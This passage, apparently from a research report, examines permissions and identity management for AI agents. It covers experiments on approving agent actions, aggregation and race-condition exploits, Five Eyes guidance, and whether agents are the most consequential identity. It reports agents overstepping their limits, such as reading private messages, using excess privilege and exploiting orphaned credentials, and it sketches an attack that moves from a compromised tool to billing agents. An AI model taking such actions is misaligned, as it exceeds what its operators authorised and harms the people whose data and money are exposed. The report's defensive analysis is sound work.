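People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, the share they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

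The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules referred 199 to the person, who approved 133.

Fatigue doesn't easily explain this result, because the people who got the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test that.

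The automated reviewer was better at detecting overreach than its blocking rate suggests. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, and people then approved nearly half of them. If the system had refused everything the reviewer referred, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

Some of the overreach was mild. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 74% of those asked also let it read private messages. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the session was too short to show how people behave after months of requests. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

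The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They would require approval where a mistake would do serious harm, for example before an agent deletes critical records.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Suppose the furniture shop lets its agent send a £20 voucher to any customer with a reasonable complaint. A fraudster writes from 500 customer accounts and collects £10,000. Each time, the agent uses the right tool, sends an allowed amount to the right address, and reveals nothing it shouldn't. Every voucher passes the checks at all five levels, because the harm comes from the vouchers' combined value.

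The aggregation gap, the lack of limits on combined actions, is one of the two main unsolved problems that Surapani and colleagues identified in their review of 89 sources on authorisation for agents. The other is enforcing rules while an agent runs.

A shared daily limit would reduce the shop's loss. With a limit of £1,500, the fraudster could get 75 vouchers, but honest customers who complained later that day would get none. A limit per customer wouldn't help, because each account asks only once. The shop would have to notice that the 500 complaints were connected, perhaps from their wording or timing.

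The count also has to be correct when many copies of the agent work at once. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee about combined actions in *Bounded Agents* assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Suppose £20 remains in the daily budget, enough for one voucher, and ten copies check the balance at the same moment. Each copy then issues a £20 voucher, and together they spend £200.

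Information can combine in the same way. An agent might tell one person which manager approves large payments and tell another when that manager is on holiday. Each fact is harmless alone, but a fraudster who has both knows when to send a false invoice. Noyan suggests banning certain combinations of permissions through company policy, and some developers in *The Perils of Agency* already restrict which tools an agent can use together. Both approaches work only for combinations someone has thought of.

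The combination may also be spread over several agents, each with modest permissions. Parisel's proposed calculation for groups of agents can flag such combinations before deployment, but it can't detect the voucher fraud, where a single agent repeats one permitted action.

### What it would cost to withhold broad access

The Australian agency and its partners, which represent the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, recommend stricter limits than any of the methods above. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether an agent is needed at all, since an organisation might be able to simplify or drop a repetitive task instead.

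In one of their scenarios, which resembles the furniture shop, a company's agent sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without reviewing its permissions properly, and the system checks authorisation only at the start. An attacker who takes over the tool can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The company could limit this attack and keep the support agent by checking each request and separating the agents.

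The two parts of the advice reduce the agent's usefulness by very different amounts. Suppose that of the shop's 1,000 daily emails, 250 are general questions about products, 600 are about a customer's own order, and 150 ask for a refund or a change. An agent that can read only the catalogue could answer 250. If it can also read the orders of the customer who is writing, it could answer 850. Broad access to every order and to refunds would let it handle the last 150, but would also add most of the danger. Withholding broad access would leave 15% of the emails to staff, while a strict reading of "non-sensitive" would leave 75%, because orders contain personal data.

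Many organisations already use agents for much more than low-risk tasks. The agencies' own guidance says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) says that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their permission systems, although Microsoft sells products for managing those permissions. Of the 18 practitioners that Salerno and colleagues interviewed, 14 used AI assistants every day, and such tools can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. The study selected people who already used agents, so it doesn't show how common daily use is. But a ban on sensitive work would rule out much of what these people do with agents.

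The agencies seem to expect some organisations to use agents for more than the low-risk work they advise. The same guidance recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. It also recommends starting with little access and adding more as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. The furniture shop could start by giving its agent access to the catalogue, add order lookups after a few months without problems, and leave refunds to its staff.

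## Are AI agents the most consequential kind of identity?

An AI agent can be the most consequential identity in an organisation, especially if it holds an administrator's access. But agents in general aren't clearly more consequential than human administrators or the accounts that build and release software. The answer depends on what each agent can do, and on whether the organisation worries more about rare disasters or frequent smaller losses. Some security specialists would respond by fixing long-standing faults in how organisations manage identities, while others would redesign identity for agents or treat each agent like an administrator.

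### The argument for the claim

Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, makes a strong version of the claim in *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Predictions* (2025). He predicts that agents will become the "biggest most privileged identity type in the enterprise" and that the worst identity incidents will begin with an agent, not a compromised employee. Token Security sells products for managing agents' identities, so it gains if customers believe this. When Apelblat made the forecast in December 2025, most agents were, by his own account, still running outside live systems.

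"Privileged" and "consequential" don't mean quite the same thing. A former administrator's forgotten account may hold every permission and do no harm for years. To show that agents are the most consequential identities, the argument also has to cover how likely harm is and how far it spreads. It has four premises:

1. Agents hold broad access.
2. Nobody can reliably predict how they will use it.
3. Delegation and speed increase the harm when something goes wrong.
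4. No other kind of identity combines all of these features.

Security leaders often report that AI systems have more access than people, but this hasn't yet been confirmed with log data. Agents are harder to predict than scripts, although the main experiments didn't include a comparison with people. An agent's speed matters mainly for harm that builds up.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether the combination is unique to agents. AppViewX's *AI Agents*, from another company that sells identity products, says that agents pair "human-like autonomy with machine speed and scale". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, describing an agent as worse than a service account in two respects: it chooses its actions at run time from inputs its developer never saw, and it can delegate to other agents.

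A human administrator can have all of these features too. She may control every server, act in ways her colleagues can't fully predict, change 10,000 machines in a minute with a short script, and create accounts and hand them to others. But an agent works this way all day, while an administrator does so occasionally and usually on purpose.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, because an identity that is fairly dangerous in every respect may do less harm than one that is extremely dangerous in a single respect.

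### Four identities compared

Suppose a software company has the four identities below. The build account belongs to the automated system that turns developers' code into a finished product and sends it to customers.

| Identity | Breadth | Predictability | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | All servers and databases, and other identities' permissions | Fairly high, if colleagues know her well | Human pace, unless she runs a script | A named person, who can explain her actions and could lose her job |
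| Build account | The company's code and every customer's copy of the product | Fixed steps, but it packages whatever code it finds | One release can reach thousands of customers | Records link each release to a developer's change |
| Payroll script | Salary records and one bank connection | High, because its code lists every step | Thousands of payments in one run | One team owns it and can rerun it |
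| Office agent | One manager's email, calendar, files and chat | Low, because a model chooses each step | Many actions a minute, day and night | Logs may name the manager, who may not know why it acted |

The agent is the least predictable of the four, but it doesn't have the broadest access, and the payroll script can act just as fast.

Its other weakness is accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe several agents that approve payments together, each with a narrow task. When a payment goes wrong, investigators have to piece together scattered logs and may not be able to tell which agent caused the error. If the payroll script makes a mistake, its owners can reproduce it by running the script again on the same data, but an agent may do something different the second time. A company also can't hold an agent legally responsible. Otsuka and colleagues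 reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

The next table gives invented figures for the expected and worst-case harm from each identity, the two measures used earlier to compare a clerk with an agent.

| Identity | Failures per year | Average harm per failure | Expected harm per year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | 1 | 12 | 12 | 1,000 |
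| Build account | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 800 |
| Payroll script | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Office agent | 10 | 3 | 30 | 200 |

The administrator can do the most harm in the worst case, and the agent ranks third. But the agent has the highest expected harm because it fails often, even though each failure does little harm.

Most organisations care about both. The company could give each identity the score

expected harm + λ × worst case

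where λ is a weight that the company sets higher the more it fears a disaster.

| Identity | λ = 0 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | 12 | 42 | 62 |
| Build account | 6 | 30 | 46 |
| Payroll script | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Office agent | 30 | 36 | 40 |

The agent ranks first as long as λ is below 0.0225. Above that, the administrator overtakes it, and above 0.04 the build account does too. A company would choose a higher λ if it could survive ten small losses but not the loss of its whole cloud account, or if it didn't trust its own estimates of how often failures happen. It can work out a worst case from a map of permissions, but it can only guess how often an agent will fail next year.

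The agent's access matters as much as the weight. If the company restricts the agent so that an average failure does harm of 1 instead of 3, the agent's expected harm falls to 10 and the administrator ranks first at any weight. The agent ranks first at any weight if the company gives it an administrator's role and it still fails ten times a year, doing at least as much harm each time as a failure by the administrator.

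These scores compare single identities. Suppose another company has two such administrators and 50 simple agents that answer questions about the staff handbook, and each agent has an expected harm of 1. The agents' expected harm totals 50 and the administrators' totals 24, although each agent's is only a twelfth of an administrator's. The company can use the totals to divide its security budget and the individual scores to decide which account to protect first. Apelblat mixes the two comparisons by predicting both that agents will outnumber people and that they will hold more sensitive permissions.

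### Objections and replies

Administrator and build accounts may have broader access than any AI agent. BeyondTrust's *How Non-Human Identities and Agentic AI Are Redefining the Rules* argues that non-human identities often have at least as much power as the most privileged human administrators. But BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, supports this mainly by counting identities, which doesn't show how much access each one has.

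Agents can act through identities more powerful than their own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that add code to a company's products and connect to its build system and cloud servers. If nobody reviews an agent's code, the agent can affect every customer, because the build account will package whatever it writes. If a second developer had to approve each change, the agent could not reach customers this way on its own.

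Companies may also guard an agent less carefully than an administrator with the same access. In CyberArk's 2025 survey, 88% of organisations counted only people as "privileged users", according to VentureBeat's *Machine identities outnumber humans 82 to 1, legacy IAM can't keep up*.

Another objection is that an agent can do only what its credentials and the flaws in other systems allow. This is true, but a human thief has the same limits and can still do harm. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that an agent acts within the identity it has, but replies that the agent will use that identity "to its full extent". That goes too far, since the more cautious models in the tool-choice experiments rarely used more privilege than they needed. NIST more carefully says that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find an orphaned credential, which still works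 although nobody is responsible for it.

The objection is still useful when a company decides what to fix. Closing a flaw or deleting an old key reduces the maximum damage possible from every identity that could have used it, whichever model an agent runs on. But a company that knows the limits of an agent's access still doesn't know how often the agent will test them.

The term "AI agent" also covers both harmless and powerful systems, so ranking all agents together hides large differences in what they can do. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories. A research agent may only search the web and write summaries, while a finance agent may check invoices and trigger payments. Most of these agents have the same basic design, in which a language model calls tools. Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that an agent's legal obligations depend on its field of work, its actions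 and the people it affects. The Australian agency and its partners likewise say that risk varies significantly with an agent's permissions and allowed actions.

However, a harmless agent can become a powerful one without anyone noticing. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without any change to the agent's code. AppViewX adds that each extra permission may look reasonable when someone grants it. Employees collect permissions too, but a promotion usually leaves a record and gives someone a reason to review their access. Surapani and colleagues would require new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or one of its tools changes.

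### Old faults in identity management

Critics of the claim also argue that the faults are old. NIST staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo make this case in their 2026 post, where they say that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. They discuss five practices:

- Employees give agents their own passwords, although security staff have told people not to share passwords for as long as passwords have existed.
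- Developers give agents permanent keys, which work for anyone who copies them.
- Companies grant access by broad role instead of by task, which they also did for people.
- Employees run agents inside their own computer accounts, which lets the agents act as them.
- Companies rely too heavily on human approval, which leads to consent fatigue.

Some of these problems already have remedies. For example, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that stays with the program the token was issued to, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

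IANS's *AI Agents Are Creating an Identity Security Crisis in 2026* (2026) similarly calls the challenge "an old problem being stress-tested by new technology".

Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to make broad access a worse problem than it is with older software, because agents work faster than people and may try several routes to a goal. An existing fault can become harmful, for example when an agent tries a forgotten password that a script had access to for years but never used.

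The age of these faults therefore says little about how consequential agents are, but it does affect the choice of remedy.

### Are agents a third kind of identity?

Some security companies argue that agents are neither people nor ordinary software. AppViewX calls them a "third identity class", and Aembit says they share properties with both users and workloads but are identical to neither. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *What's shaping the AI agent security market in 2026* describes agents as "the next evolution of machine identities", although the company's *Securing AI Agents* calls them a new form of privileged identity. Commercial interests may affect both views, because a new class of identity could need a new product, while an extension of an old class suits a company that already sells tools for managing it.

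There is also a technical argument for treating agents as a third kind of identity. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, workload identity suits closed systems, where a company already knows which programs should communicate. The payroll script connects to the same bank every month, but an agent booking a business trip may need to connect to an airline's system that nobody registered in advance. South adds that a workload's identity confirms what the program is, but an agent's behaviour also matters.

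Surapani and colleagues list four differences between agents and conventional service accounts. An agent decides which operations a task requires. Parts of it may exist only briefly, though their actions have lasting effects. The tools available to it can change. A single request may pass through several agents and services. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying security principles are well established, but argue that existing mechanisms don't deal with this combination.

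Surapani and colleagues would have companies record who operates an agent, which person or process authorised it, what tools it has, what the limits of its task are and how long its authority lasts. An ordinary service account's record may lack several of these details.

But a third kind of identity may not require new technology. Aembit proposes a "blended identity" that combines the context of the agent and its user. This resembles the existing on-behalf-of token, which identifies both the user and the agent.

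### What organisations should do differently

NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo and the Five Eyes agencies would all build on existing security practice. Suppose a company is about to launch an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Fisher and Galluzzo would have the company compare its identity practices with established standards, then give the agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials. The Five Eyes agencies recommend agents only for low-risk work, so they would be more cautious about giving an agent this task. They would also want the company to assume that the agent may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize being able to reverse its actions over efficiency.

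Many people who write identity standards agree with building on what exists. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by contributors to a draft standard for agents, says, "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The draft is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, from the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The July version (IETF, 2026) explains how to apply or extend existing standards instead of defining new protocols. A working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version.

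Assembly may not be enough, though. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. A newer extension to OAuth can carry such details, but no vocabulary for describing the task a person has approved is widely used yet. Until someone develops one, a company can't enforce "pay this supplier for the chairs we ordered" across several firms' systems.

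Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that identity for agents must start from first principles. They compare people and agents in four ways:

- A person has a body, while an agent consists of software and settings that someone can change.
- A person continues from day to day, while an agent's working context often resets.
- A fingerprint stays the same, while an agent may behave differently when given identical inputs.
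- A person has legal rights and duties, while an agent has only the authority that a person or organisation passes to it.

They define an agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what its operators declare it to be and what observers see it do. For the invoice agent, this would mean recording the approved model, instructions and tools, then checking that the running agent and its behaviour still match that record. If a supplier replaced the model, the agent's certificate could remain valid, but the company would have to assess the agent again.

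The comparison with people doesn't fully support designing new identity systems for agents from scratch. Identity checks don't guarantee how people will behave either. A fingerprint proves who a clerk is, but not that she will approve only honest invoices. Organisations also already have identity systems for software, so they don't have to adapt human ones for agents. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate one of these software systems, SPIFFE, as ready for use, although only for identifying programs.

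Their stronger point is that a supplier can change an agent's model, instructions and tools between tasks, which has no close equivalent for an employee. But they conclude that closing the remaining gaps requires basic research, which is little help to a company about to launch an agent.

The third approach is to govern agents as privileged users. In *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*, an article for the identity company Okta, Prince (2026) recommends privileged access management, the controls companies use for administrators. A company would search its systems for unregistered agents, keep agents' passwords and keys in a secure vault, and lend each credential only when an agent needs it. BeyondTrust recommends the same kind of just-in-time access for, say, an agent that needs the payroll database only once a month.

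This approach suits the invoice agent, which can move money, but would be excessive for an agent that can only read the staff handbook. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy controls can lead employees to set up agents in secret, so treating every agent as an administrator could leave a company with less control. A vault, like short-lived tokens, also protects less against prompt injection than against theft.

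### How experts rank work on agent permissions

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda for the whole field of AI security, from the theft of AI models to secure code. Fourteen workshop participants scored the priorities for importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each one would be to carry out. The priority closest to the dispute over agents' access was to develop detailed permission frameworks that organisations can enforce and audit.

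| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3rd | Outside the top ten |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10th | 4th |

Only a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents, ranked above permission frameworks for importance. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance, effort and how much work is already under way, so permission frameworks may have missed the list because they are difficult to build, others are already working on them, or both.

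The panel was small, and some of the people who wrote the agenda work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. One co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests, and independent reviewers checked whether the interests had influenced the recommendations.

The experts ranked areas of work and didn't compare agents with other identities, so a high rank for permission frameworks doesn't mean they considered agents more dangerous than administrators. Their ten most cost-effective priorities also include stricter background checks for people with access to sensitive AI systems.
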